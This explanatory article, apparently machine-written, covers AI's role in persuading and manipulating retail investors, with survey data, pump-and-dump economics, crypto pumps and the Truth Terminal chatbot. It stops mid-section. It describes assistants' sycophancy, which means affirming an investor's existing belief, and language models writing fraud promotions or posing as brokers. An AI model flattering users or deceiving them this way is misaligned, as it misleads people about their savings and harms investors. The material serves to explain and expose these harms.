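# AI-generated persuasion and manipulation of retail investors

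## What are touting, market manipulation and investment advice, and where does AI come in?

Retail investors are people who invest their own money, such as a nurse who buys a few hundred dollars of shares on a phone app, rather than funds, banks and other professionals. Promoters, advisers and fraudsters have long competed for their attention through newsletters, cold calls and message boards. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text to write and converse, now do part of that work. They can draft stock promotions and chat with a fraudster's intended victims, and they also answer investors who ask what to do with their savings.

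Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Investors in the United States* that 34% of American adults hold securities outside retirement accounts. They surveyed 2,861 of these investors in the second half of 2024 for the education foundation of FINRA, the self-regulatory body of US brokers. Four in ten had less than $50,000 in non-retirement accounts, and individual stocks were the most common holding. About a quarter of respondents, and 61% of those under 35, at least sometimes acted on the recommendations of a social media personality. Half said they would invest in a hypothetical offer with a "guaranteed, risk-free" return of 25% a year, a textbook sign of fraud. They had no money at stake, so the share who would really invest is probably lower, but only 21% turned the offer down outright.

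Touting means publicly recommending an asset while being paid to do so or standing to gain if its price rises. A fitness YouTuber who accepts $5,000 from a small mining company to tell subscribers that its shares are about to rise sharply is touting. *Social Media and Stock Tip Scams*, an investor alert by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), uses the word more narrowly to mean promotion without proper disclosure of the pay. The broader definition also covers promoters who disclose everything and unpaid shareholders who profit if readers buy.

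In a pump-and-dump, someone buys an asset, raises its price through misleading promotion or coordinated buying, and then sells to the people who followed. For example, a man might buy shares in a nearly dormant company at 20 cents, fill a forum with rumours of a takeover, and sell to the forum's readers at 90 cents. Pump-and-dumps are one form of market manipulation, which is any conduct that creates a false price or a false impression of supply, demand or value. A trader can also manipulate a market without saying anything, by selling the same shares back and forth between two brokerage accounts until a rarely traded stock looks busy. Other forms push the price down. SEC staff describe fraudsters who spread bad rumours about a company and buy its shares once the price has dropped. The staff also warn that a listing on a major exchange doesn't protect a stock from manipulation, although very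 small companies are easier targets.

Investment advice is a recommendation about what to buy, sell or hold, usually fitted to the person asking. A planner who looks at a couple's mortgage and pensions and tells them to move $20,000 from shares into bonds is giving advice. A magazine article that explains what a bond is is not advice, and the law treats it much more lightly. Chatbots give both advice and general explanations, sometimes in one answer. In the European Union, investment advice requires authorisation, and Euronews (2025) reported, citing the EU's markets authority, that no publicly available AI tool was authorised. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) distinguishes between chatbots by purpose. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, general-purpose chatbots fall outside regulation, while a tool set up specifically to give financial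 advice would probably fall within the authority's remit. US law has its own test of who counts as an investment adviser, which depends partly on pay.

### Persuading a person and manipulating one

Manipulation can also refer to influencing people's reasoning rather than prices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study that tested a model on about 10,000 people, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, according to how each works. A rational persuader is open about the goal and offers facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting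 information. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

Two messages can promote the same share, one through persuasion and the other through manipulation. In the first, the sender sets out the company's revenue and debts, links to the accounts, and discloses that they own stock. In the second, the sender tells readers that forty members of the group have already bought and that the chance to buy ends at three o'clock.

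Akbulut and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm, which they say every attempt at manipulation involves, is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm arises only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interest. If a reader ignores the three o'clock message, or buys and the share happens to double, there is only process harm. If a reader of the candid message buys and the company goes bankrupt, there is a loss without manipulation, a kind of case the study leaves aside. Legislators often care more about outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

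The word "deliberately" in the definition describes a fraudster well, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a language model to subvert someone's reasoning deliberately. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, as a proxy for process harm, and separately measuring whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. That works for a model instructed to push a product. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its user is a harder case, and a common one because of how developers build chatbots.

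### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run the model through an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the fragment of text that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is poor at conversation. It may follow a question with more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of instructions paired with good answers. People, and now sometimes other models, then compare alternative answers to the same request, and more training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. The result is an AI assistant, the sort of chatbot that companies offer to the public. ChatGPT is the best known.

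Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to favour the user's stated view over an independent assessment, can arise at the rating stage. People like to be told they are right, so a rater who cannot easily check an answer may score it higher for agreeing with them. The rating doesn't show whether the answer pleased because it was correct or because it was agreeable, so training strengthens both qualities. If an investor types "I'm convinced this lithium miner will triple, should I add to my position?", a sycophantic assistant leans towards yes. Had the same investor written that the miner looked shaky, it would have leaned towards selling. This differs from a bullish bias, which is a tendency to describe an asset as likely to rise whatever the user thinks of it.

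*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) raises the possibility that a sycophantic assistant, one that only affirms what investors already believe, would leave their portfolios unchanged. On the platform in that study, however, investors did shift towards index funds on average. Sycophancy is more worrying when the belief came from a promoter, because the investor may mistake the chatbot's agreement for a second opinion.

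### The parts AI can play

The simplest use of a language model is to write promotions. A person decides which stock to push and where to post, and the model writes the newsletter, forum comments or video script. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, a review by a Canadian regulator, gives several reasons why this helps fraudsters. Drafting takes less time and effort, so more people can run a scam. The text no longer has the clumsy grammar that used to warn readers. A model can also tailor the text to its recipient, such as by copying a relative's email style. An honest company's marketing department gets the same benefits, so using a model does not by itself make a promotion fraudulent.

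A model can also operate many accounts, posting and replying under different names so that one promoter looks like a crowd. Group-IB's *Social Media Pump-and-Dump Investment Scam* describes more than 20 fake WhatsApp accounts that impersonated the same Australian economist in a scheme to promote a stock on the US exchange NASDAQ. The scheme used AI in its advertising, attracting victims with deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio in the likeness of a real person. But the number of accounts does not show whether a model or people wrote the WhatsApp messages.

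Much of the deception happens in private conversation. The SEC staff describe a typical investment-club scam, in which someone clicks on a social media advertisement and lands in a group chat of fake experts. A supposed adviser there recommends shares in well-known companies, and those purchases may do well, which builds trust. The adviser then recommends a smaller company and asks for screenshots of the purchase, and soon afterwards the price collapses. In other versions the money goes to a fake trading platform, so the scammers manipulate the victim without manipulating a market. Exchanging friendly messages with hundreds of targets for weeks takes a lot of labour, which a language model could supply. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relays an FBI warning that chat generators and deepfakes are becoming more lifelike, making fraud harder to detect.

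In all these cases, someone else directed the AI at the investor. When investors themselves ask a chatbot about their portfolio, there may be no fraudster involved. The AI is then an adviser in the everyday sense, and any harm comes from error, sycophancy or bias in its recommendations. The Ontario Securities Commission classes such tools as decision support, separately from scams, and lists advantages for them, chiefly cheaper advice for people who could not otherwise get any.

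Some frauds only claim to use AI. The same review describes an application that claimed to use "quantum AI" and advertised returns of up to 2.2% a day. Compounded over a year of trading days, that rate would turn $1,000 into roughly $240,000. This type of fraud needs no working AI, and Canadian regulators issued an alert about a company called QuantumAI in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released. Making false or exaggerated claims that a product or service uses AI is known as AI-washing. A scheme can also use AI while making false claims about it, for example if a language model writes the advertisements for a trading robot that doesn't exist. The distinction matters for remedies, because a ban on misleading claims about AI covers the nonexistent robot but not a model that poses as a human broker. A legitimate chatbot that gives one-sided advice is a largely separate problem from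 either.

### How many investors ask an AI, and how much they report losing to fraud

Estimates of how many retail investors consult AI range from about one in seven to well over half, largely because pollsters ask different people different questions. In June 2026, YouGov asked 854 Americans who invest without a financial adviser where they learn about investment products and strategies. AI tools came up in 14% of answers, and in 25% among Generation Z. Baldinger cites recent surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used AI for investment information or to support financial decisions. Someone who had used a chatbot only once could be counted in those higher figures but might not name AI as a source in YouGov's poll.

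A study published in June by the French markets regulator, the AMF (2026), shows how much reported AI use depends on the wording of the question, even within a single country. The study surveyed 2,120 adults in September and October 2025. Only 11% named AI as a source of information before investing, though the share was 19% among stock market investors and 33% among holders of crypto-assets. When asked whether they use AI to guide or modify their investments, 33% of people with investment products said occasionally and 8% said frequently. A survey of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries by the trading platform eToro, reported by Euronews, found that nearly one in five used AI tools to make or adjust portfolio decisions. These results suggest that a sizeable minority of investors occasionally use AI in their investment decisions, and that far fewer do so frequently. However, the French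 fieldwork is more than a year old, and use has probably grown since.

Younger people are much more likely to use AI for investing. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people in Britain aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year, and around two-thirds used AI for help with investing occasionally or regularly. Many misunderstood how they were protected, with 44% believing that regulation covers AI-generated financial information and 32% expecting compensation if the advice went wrong. More of them trusted AI tools (56%) than the press (46%). Trust is much lower among adults of all ages. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp's report for the polling firm Gallup, found that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it, but only 3% of all US adults had a great deal of confidence in its expertise.

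Official figures for fraud losses do not isolate AI's contribution. The FBI put reported losses to investment fraud at $8.6 billion for 2025, more than for any other type of internet crime. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reported $7.9 billion for the same year, about half of the fraud losses in its data, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Adding the two figures could count some losses twice, because a victim can complain to both agencies. Both figures include losses to invented funds and fake platforms as well as manipulated stocks.

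The FBI has begun to label complaints that mention AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article on the bureau's annual report, investment-fraud complaints with that label accounted for $632 million in losses in 2025, about 7% of the category. The label depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. Someone who spent a month chatting with a language model that posed as a broker may never have suspected it, so SecureWorld treats the FBI's AI figures as a floor. But they may not be a strict floor for fraud carried out with AI, because someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot" could also mention AI, even if the scammer didn't use it.

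Age complicates any link between the survey figures and the losses, because the Americans who lose the most to online fraud are mostly not the ones asking a chatbot which shares to buy. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of the $20.9 billion that Americans lost to internet crime of every kind in 2025, according to *New FBI Report* from AARP, the US organisation for older people. In the YouGov survey, only 4% of baby boomers who invest without an adviser used AI to learn about investments.

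## How does a stock pump-and-dump make money, and who loses?

A pump-and-dump is profitable only if other people buy at the raised price. Buying a stock pushes its price up and selling pushes it back down, so a group that bought a million shares and then simply sold them would pay rising prices and then accept falling ones. Economists call this the unravelling problem. Manipulators get around it by attracting buyers for their shares before the price falls.

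### From the first purchase to the collapse

The group first chooses a stock whose price a modest amount of money can move, usually in a very small company. *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?* (Leuz, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) studied 470 schemes aimed at German investors. Before the promotion began, the median company had a share price of €0.69 and a market value (the share price times the number of shares) of €11 million. FINRA's *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams* warns that fraudsters increasingly target low-priced stocks on national exchanges.

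The group then quietly acquires shares, on the open market or in private deals with the company. Executives who join a scheme may already own many. Members of the group may also trade shares back and forth among themselves, which is called wash trading. More than half of the stocks in the German study had risen just before the promotion started, probably because of such trades.

Manipulators then promote the stock. Aggarwal and Wu's *Stock Market Manipulations* (2006) covers 142 cases that the SEC pursued between 1990 and 2001, 56% of which involved rumours. Promotion can be cheap. Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, made $800,000 by manipulating stocks 11 times through posts on Yahoo Finance message boards.

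As followers' orders arrive, the group sells to them, usually in small batches so that its own selling doesn't stop the rise. SEC staff call it scalping when someone recommends a stock to drive up its price and then sells at the inflated price. Unlike their definition of a pump-and-dump, their definition of scalping doesn't mention false statements. Once the group has sold all its shares, it has no reason to keep promoting the stock or supporting its price. New buyers stop arriving, and followers who try to sell find few people willing to pay close to what the followers paid.

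### Why a small float makes the price easy to move

A company's public float is the part of its shares that ordinary investors can trade. Founders, executives and other long-term holders own the rest. The size of the float matters because a buy order takes the cheapest shares on offer first, and the quoted price is normally the price of the latest trade. Suppose the owners of a small stock offer 2,000 shares at $1.00, another 2,000 at $1.10 and 1,000 at $1.30. Someone who orders 5,000 shares pays $5,500 and raises the price by 30%. In a large company, sellers might offer hundreds of thousands of shares within a cent or two of the last price, and the same order would have no visible effect.

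Aggarwal and Wu express this as a supply curve, P = a + bQ, where P is the price, Q is the number of shares that buyers want, a is the price when nobody is buying, and b is the amount by which each additional share raises the price. In their model, halving the number of available shares doubles b, other things being equal. So fraudsters often buy up a large part of the float before they promote a stock, and followers have to compete for what remains. Some promoters even advertise the shortage. One 2006 email in the German study touted a six-cent stock as "VERY tightly held".

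An underwriter, the firm that sells a company's shares to the public for the first time, can create a shortage of those shares on the first day of trading. The SEC alleged that the brokerage Duke & Company did this with Paravant Computer Systems in June 1996. Duke sold Paravant's shares at $5.00, many of them to friendly customers on the condition that they sell them straight back. It had also lined up retail customers to buy once trading opened. The price reached $9.875 on the first day. On the second day, Duke sold shares to those retail customers for $10.75 to $13.375 each. It made over $10 million from the scheme.

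Eleven small companies completed offerings with the underwriter Bancroft after spring 2024, and most of their share prices soared and then collapsed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Dunshee (2026) reports that the SEC has since allowed NASDAQ to refuse a new listing if third parties seem likely to manipulate its price.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical company has 20 million shares, of which 3 million trade freely at about $1.00. A group buys 1 million of them over two months, paying $1.20 on average as its buying raises the price to $1.40. It then spends $300,000 on promotion. Followers drive the price to a peak of $5.00, but the group receives only $3.50 a share on average because it starts selling before the peak and finishes after it. The price then falls to $0.80. The example assumes that followers buy only the group's shares and that some of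 them together still hold all of those shares at the end.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Group's purchases | 1 million × $1.20 | $1.2 million |
| Group's sales | 1 million × $3.50 | $3.5 million |
| Group's profit after promotion | $3.5m − $1.2m − $0.3m | $2.0 million |
| Value of followers' shares after the collapse | 1 million × $0.80 | $0.8 million |
| Followers' loss | $3.5m − $0.8m | $2.7 million |

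The followers lose $700,000 more than the group keeps. Of that difference, $300,000 pays for the promotion. The other $400,000 goes to the original shareholders, who sold to the group at $1.20 instead of holding a stock that ended at $0.80.

Some followers profit at the expense of others. Someone who buys 1,000 shares at $2.00 and sells them to another follower at $4.50 makes $2,500. If the buyer holds them until the price falls to $0.80, that person loses $3,700. Trades between followers change who bears the loss, but they don't reduce the group's total loss.

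The fall in market value exaggerates the damage. The company is worth $100 million on paper at the peak and $16 million after the collapse. That $84 million fall is about 31 times what the followers lost, because most of the shares were never traded.

Real manipulators also sell well below the peak. Shares in WAMEX Holdings, a New York company that said it would run an electronic stock-trading system, rose from $1.375 to $22 between December 1999 and June 2000. According to the SEC's allegations, which Aggarwal and Wu summarise, two executives, a promoter and several others moved several million shares into accounts that the promoter controlled under other names, then traded through those accounts to push up the price. They also announced $6.9 million of funding, most of which the company had not received. They sold 6.9 million shares for a profit of just over $24 million, or about $3.50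 a share.

### Why people buy into a rising price

Buying after a price rise can be reasonable, because a sudden burst of buying sometimes means that the buyer knows something other investors don't. Aggarwal and Wu's model is based on this idea. Investors in the model see prices, trading volume and rumours, but they can't see who is buying. The buyer may be an insider with good news about the company or a manipulator who knows that there is none.

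This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. Suppose a share will be worth $5 if the company has good news and nothing if it doesn't. The chance of good news is one in five, so the share starts at $1. Followers then see heavy buying and judge that there is a 60% chance that an informed buyer is behind it. The share is now worth 60% of $5, or $3, to them. The manipulator buys until the price reaches about $2. Many followers then compete for shares until the price reaches almost $3, and the manipulator sells to them at that price. The scheme works in the model because the followers want twice as many shares as the manipulator has to sell.

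The manipulator's profit depends on the followers' trust. If followers thought there was only a 20% chance that the buyer was informed, they would still value the share at $1 and would not pay more for it. Manipulators therefore need a market in which informed buyers cause enough of the price rises.

Manipulators also benefit from having many followers, because followers bid against each other and push the price up. With only one follower, the price in this example would stop at $2. Aggarwal and Wu conclude that having more people search for information normally makes prices more accurate, but can make them less accurate when manipulators are present.

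The evidence for the crowd effect is suggestive. Aggarwal and Wu compared manipulated stocks with above-median trading to those with below-median trading. Between the start and end of the schemes, prices rose 388 percentage points more in the busier group. They treat heavy trading as a sign of many followers, but about 40% of their 142 cases involved wash trades or accounts under other names, so manipulators produced some of that trading. A soaring price also attracts traders, so the price rise could have caused some of the heavy trading.

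### Prices before, during and after a scheme

Almost half of the SEC's 142 cases involved stocks that traded over the counter, through dealers rather than on an exchange, and only three involved the New York Stock Exchange. Brokers took part in 64% of the cases and company insiders in 48%, which fits the idea that a manipulator must appear to have real information. Aggarwal and Wu found complete price records for 51 of the stocks. The median scheme lasted 202 days.

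On average, prices rose 221% by the midpoint of the scheme and another 174% from then to the end. A few very large gains probably pull these averages up, since the daily returns are extremely skewed. In the year after the scheme, prices fell by 27% on average. That left them above their starting level, although the model predicts they should end up below it.

The 27% figure probably understates followers' losses. In some cases the price had already crashed before the date when the SEC says the manipulation ended. The figure also describes stocks rather than individual investors, and those who bought near the peak would have lost more than 27%.

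Trading volume also jumped. On an average day in the year before a scheme, 0.8% of a company's shares changed hands, compared with 3.9% during the scheme and 3.7% in the year after. Volatility, the standard deviation of daily returns, averaged 24% before, 57% during and 12% after. Manipulated stocks were more volatile than similar stocks in all three periods, so manipulators may prefer stocks that already swing widely. An investor who sees a sharp rise and heavy trading in such a stock can't safely conclude that either good news or fraud is the cause.

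Heavy trading by a coordinated group does not always raise a stock's price much. *Market Manipulation* studied the stock pools of the 1920s, in which groups of investors traded a stock together. It found unusual volume but only modest average price increases, and no evidence that the pools harmed small investors. Investigators at the time were looking for manipulation on the New York Stock Exchange, where stocks may have been too widely traded for a pool to push prices far.

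Aggarwal and Wu could study only the schemes that the SEC caught, and more skilful manipulators may behave differently. Nobody has a reliable count of the schemes it missed. The best estimates concern another form of manipulation, in which someone trades just before the market closes to shift the day's final price. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, estimate that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated this way and that authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of the cases. *Closing price manipulation and the integrity of stock exchanges*, a thesis, estimates that roughly 300 cases go undetected or unprosecuted for each one prosecuted. That ratio may be too high for pump-and-dumps, because their promoters have to attract public attention. But Neupane, Rhee and colleagues, in *Trade-based manipulation*, found a pump-and-dump pattern in Indian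 share offerings that regulators had apparently never pursued. Many of the large trades came from a syndicate that was also active in the prosecuted cases.

### Who buys, and how much they lose

Price records don't show who lost money, so Leuz and colleagues used the trading records of about 113,000 randomly chosen clients of a large German online bank. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, had identified 263 of the 470 schemes they studied. The researchers found the others by searching consumer protection sites, message boards and blogs for complaints about stock tips. Their sample therefore includes schemes that BaFin had not investigated, but it omits any that neither BaFin nor the public noticed. The schemes found through this search date from 2002 to 2015, before trading apps and social media tips became as common as they are now.

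Nearly 8% of active investors bought into at least one pump-and-dump scheme, and they lost nearly 30% on average, according to a study by Leuz and colleagues published in *Management Science* in August 2026. The average loss was €770, about 1% of the €68,600 in the average participant's account. The study covered active clients of an online broker, so the 8% does not apply to everyone who owns shares.

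The loss is much smaller than the 77% in the invented example, partly because real followers can sell on the way down and prices don't always fall as far. Sixty days after the start of a promotion, the average share price had dropped from €3.06 to €1.55 and the median from €0.69 to €0.40. Leuz and colleagues calculate that the companies they could track lost €8.9 billion in market value over that period. They warn that investors probably lost much less, because the manipulators often owned many of the shares and wash trades may have inflated the starting prices.

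The typical participant was a married man of 46 who lived in a suburb and described himself as tolerant of risk. That profile does little to predict who will take part, because active clients who stayed out of the schemes were similar in age, sex and marital status. The two groups differed more in how they invested. Participants held 28% of their money in penny stocks, defined as shares priced below €5, and traded more often.

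Some investors took part in more than one scheme. They traded even more than one-time participants, with 81 purchases in the previous year against 48, and held 37% of their portfolios in penny stocks against 23%. Their returns were more volatile but seem to have been better on average. Some may treat a promoted stock as a lottery ticket, or expect to sell before the crash. Leuz and colleagues argue that speculating day traders, one of several types of participant they identify, should not count as prey. Others may return without recognising the pattern, because they keep buying the kind of stock that promoters choose. Trading records can't show which explanation applies to which investor. The average loss also combines these groups, so if some day traders made money, the other participants lost more than 30% on average.

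A warning that a stock is probably being pumped might protect someone who believes the promotion, but it could attract a gambler who hopes to profit from the rise. Leuz and colleagues therefore doubt that standard disclosures would deter every type of participant.

Account data also cannot isolate the effect of a particular message. The bank's records show who bought a promoted stock and when, but not who had read the promotion. A client might have bought after receiving an email, receiving a phone call, or noticing that the price was rising, and wash trades may have started the rise before the first email went out. Nearly a fifth of the campaigns used more than one channel. To measure the effect of the wording itself, researchers would have to show different messages to randomly chosen people, which they could not ethically do with a live fraud.

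## How do cryptocurrency pumps differ from stock pumps?

Someone who promotes a worthless stock has to convince followers that the company is worth more than its price. Many cryptocurrency groups skip this step and openly tell members they are about to pump a coin. They organise on Telegram and Discord, messaging apps where users can use aliases. *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump* (2019) identified nearly 5,000 pumps on the two apps.

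### How an announced pump runs

*The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2018) traced the messages of more than 300 Telegram channels and found that pumps follow a routine. An organiser advertises a channel on forums until it has enough members, typically over 1,000. A few days before a pump, the organiser announces the date, time and exchange but not the coin, and members move money to that exchange. Countdown messages repeat the rules, which include buying fast, advertising the coin to outsiders and holding it for several minutes so that they can join in.

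At the appointed time, the organiser posts the coin's name, usually as an image that software can't easily read. Members rush to buy, and the price peaks, then collapses. Within half an hour the organiser posts a review that typically gives only the starting price and the peak. Newcomers who scroll through the channel's history see a series of large gains that few members could have earned.

On 14 November 2018, at least four channels pumped BVB, a dormant coin made for fans of the German football club Borussia Dortmund. The fastest channel posted the coin's name at 19:30:04. Someone bought within a second, probably using automated software, and the price roughly tripled to its peak in 18 seconds. The slowest channel posted the name at 19:30:23, when the price was already at its peak, so members who relied on it had no chance of a profit. Three and a half minutes into the pump, the coin was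 trading below its opening price.

Organisers profit because they know the coin's name and can buy it before anyone else. Some also offer members the name early in exchange for recruits or money. *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Li, Shin and Wang, 2025) describes a group that sent the name half a second early to members who had recruited four others, and 3.5 seconds early to those who had recruited 50. *Twitter and cryptocurrency pump-and-dumps* (Ardia and Bluteau, 2023) reproduces another channel's offer to give paying members the name 12 to 24 hours early.

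### Prices, profits and losses

Organisers announce these pumps, so researchers can find them without waiting for a prosecution and know to the second when each one started. Li and colleagues studied 500 pumps on the exchanges Binance, Bittrex and Yobit, and another 1,496 on PancakeSwap, a marketplace that records every trade and the trader's wallet address on a public blockchain. Dhawan and Putniņš (2023) studied 355 pumps on Binance and Yobit in *A New Wolf in Town?*.

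| Study | Pumps | Period | Insiders' estimated return | Insiders' estimated profit per pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Livshits | 412 (348 with price data) | June 2018 to February 2019 | 18% | $3,200 |
| Li and colleagues, three exchanges | 500 | May 2017 to August 2018 | 18% | $10,000 |
| Li and colleagues, PancakeSwap | 1,496 | September 2020 to December 2021 | 152% | $1,300 |
| Dhawan and Putniņš | 355 | December 2017 to June 2018 | 25% | $17,000 |

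The manipulators' profits are estimates because exchange records don't identify traders. Dhawan and Putniņš attribute all purchases in the two hours before the announcement to the manipulators, while Li and colleagues count purchases in the last ten minutes. Some of those buyers may have been outsiders who guessed the coin. Xu and Livshits trained a model to predict the target coin from unusual trading beforehand, and a simulated strategy based on it returned 60% in eleven weeks on small investments.

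Estimates of the price rise depend on how researchers measure it. Dhawan and Putniņš measured the price at each pump's peak and found an average rise of 65%. Li and colleagues used a fixed window, from ten minutes before the announcement to one minute after it, and found a rise of nearly 25% on the three exchanges and 114% on PancakeSwap, where coins are smaller. Trading volume on the exchanges rose more than a hundredfold.

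The median cryptocurrency pump in Dhawan and Putniņš's sample peaked after about a minute and a half, and prices returned to their earlier level within two days, often within an hour. The stock schemes Aggarwal and Wu studied typically ran for months.

As in the stock market, thin trading makes a coin's price easier to move. Dhawan and Putniņš found that organisers most often chose coins in the second-lowest quarter by number of trades. In the lowest quarter, they may struggle to buy enough coins before the pump. But size protects coins less than it seems to protect stocks. The largest fifth of the coins that Li and colleagues studied on the three exchanges had an average market value of $144 million, and their prices still rose 18%.

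Members who buy late pay for the insiders' profits. On the three exchanges, someone who bought in the first ten seconds could make 6.5% on average by selling at the best moment. After 20 seconds, the average buyer could not make money. In one sample of actual trades from the PancakeSwap wallets, about 95% of the outsiders' purchases came more than 20 seconds after the announcement, and those buyers lost 41% on average. The faster outsiders in that sample lost 9.5%, although another calculation in the study shows an average gain for purchases in the first 30 seconds.

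Pumps may also hurt people who never join one. In November 2017, Bittrex threatened to close the accounts of people who took part in pumps. Over the following days, prices of coins listed there rose 6% to 15% relative to similar coins elsewhere. In October 2018, Yobit announced that it would pump randomly chosen coins itself, and prices of its coins fell 12% to 16% relative to similar coins. Li and colleagues conclude that pumps probably reduce prices and trading by driving other investors away. The Yobit result is harder to interpret, because customers had also just learned that their exchange was willing to manipulate its own market.

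### Why people knowingly join

The followers in Aggarwal and Wu's model buy because they think someone else has good news about the company. That can't explain an announced cryptocurrency pump, because the organiser doesn't claim to have good news about the coin. Dhawan and Putniņš read the messages for 70 randomly chosen pumps and found none that suggested the coin was undervalued.

A simple model shows why joining a pump is a bad bet. In one example, a coin starts at $5, each purchase raises its price by 20 cents, and each sale lowers it by the same amount. The organisers buy 10 coins, taking the price to $7. They then announce the coin's name, and 100 followers buy one coin each, taking the price to $27. Everyone then sells in random order until the price is back at $5.

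On average, the followers pay $17.10 and receive $15.90, a loss of $1.20 each. The organisers sell at the same average price but paid only $6.10, and they make $98 in total. Some followers still do very well, since the first to buy pays $7.20 and the first person to sell receives $26.80.

That spread of outcomes attracts two kinds of people, according to Dhawan and Putniņš. Overconfident traders believe they can sell near the peak more often than others can. If they overestimate their speed enough, they expect to profit from a game they should expect to lose. Gamblers may understand the odds but like a small chance of a large win.

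In the model, a series of pumps can resemble a lottery, although a single pump does not resemble one much because its gains and losses are roughly symmetrical. In an example with different numbers, the study finds that a gambler who starts with $6 would choose to keep playing until they reach $245 or go broke. Their chance of reaching $245 is about 0.9% by the model's formula, but the plan appeals to them because people tend to overweight small probabilities.

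The evidence for this account is of mixed quality. Dhawan and Putniņš could not observe individuals, so they measured overconfidence by the gains in a group's last two pumps, on the theory that people credit their own skill for past success. They measured the appetite for gambling by the revenue of Bitcoin gambling sites. Trading in a pump was 38% higher when the overconfidence measure was at its 75th percentile than at its 25th, and 24% higher for the same difference in the gambling measure. But large recent gains could also attract newcomers who are misinformed rather than overconfident, since the organisers' reviews leave out the losses.

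The wallet data are closer to a direct test. Li and colleagues found that people were more likely to join pumps if they usually bought very cheap coins, a common sign of a taste for gambling, or if they sold often, a common sign of overconfidence. Less experienced traders also joined more.

Late buyers who made money in one pump were 14 percentage points more likely to join the same channel's next one. The overall rate was about 10%. They also lost more in that next pump than late buyers who had lost money the first time. This suggests some participants mistake luck for skill. However, cheap coins and frequent selling are indirect measures, and a wallet could belong to a trading program rather than an overconfident person.

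### Buyers who may not know about the pump

Some people who buy a pumped coin have not seen the announcement. In 27 of the 70 pumps whose messages Dhawan and Putniņš read, organisers urged members to hold the coin longer so that outsiders would buy it. For those outsiders, the scheme resembles an ordinary stock pump.

Ardia and Bluteau looked for such buyers on Twitter (now X). They collected 1,160 announced pumps on Binance and kept the 322 in which trading jumped at the announcement, all between February 2019 and February 2022. Prices were higher when there were unusually many tweets about a coin in the half hour before a pump, with a one-standard-deviation increase in tweets associated with an extra return of 0.8%. The same increase was not associated with a larger fall in the first half hour after the pump, but it was associated with an extra fall of 1.6% over the rest of the first 12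 hours. Ardia and Bluteau infer that people who hear about a coin on Twitter sell too late and lose money.

Their next test, which separated tweets containing the word "pump" or "dump" from all others, complicates that conclusion. Only tweets containing one of those words were associated with both the early rise and the later fall. The other tweets, which gave no hint of a scheme, were associated with higher prices in the half hour after the pump, when members were trying to sell. Unsuspecting readers may therefore have been some of the buyers that members needed. The data cover tweets and prices, not the trades of individual Twitter users, so the evidence for both conclusions about who bought and sold is indirect.

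Promoters were automating some of this work before ChatGPT existed. In a study described by the USC Viterbi School of Engineering, researchers found bots amplifying pumps on Twitter. Many of the fake accounts were easy to identify because they used photos of dogs and were created on the same date.

A well-known person can move a coin's price without a pump group. Blockchain Research Lab's *The "Musk Effect"* (2022) found unusually high returns and trading volume after 47 crypto-related Twitter events involving Elon Musk. Large crowds can also move prices. *The Doge of Wall Street* (2021) uses the term "crowd pump" for episodes in early 2021 in which Reddit communities copied the GameStop stock rally with Dogecoin and Ripple.

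Recommendations from less famous influencers have a smaller initial effect, and the gains don't last. *The Crypto-influencers* (Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) examined about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent influencers over the two years to December 2022. The coins gained an average of 1.83% on the first day, according to The Evidence-Based Investor's *What happens when you follow Kim Kardashian’s crypto advice?* Within a month they had a cumulative loss of nearly 7%, according to CryptoRank's *Crypto Influencers Exposed*. Influencers selling to their followers could produce this pattern, but so could sincere enthusiasts drawing a burst of attention to coins that weren't worth the higher price.

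### Truth Terminal and the GOAT memecoin

Memecoins are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, characters or trends. They usually have little or no practical use, so their price depends almost entirely on attention. In October 2024, a chatbot's posts helped push the paper value of a new memecoin into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The chatbot, Truth Terminal, posted on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, created it, according to Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* BeInCrypto reported that Ayrey had earlier set up an endless conversation between two copies of the language model Claude 3 Opus, and that Truth Terminal grew out of that project. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. In the same exchange, the bot suggested launching a token, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded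 by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*.

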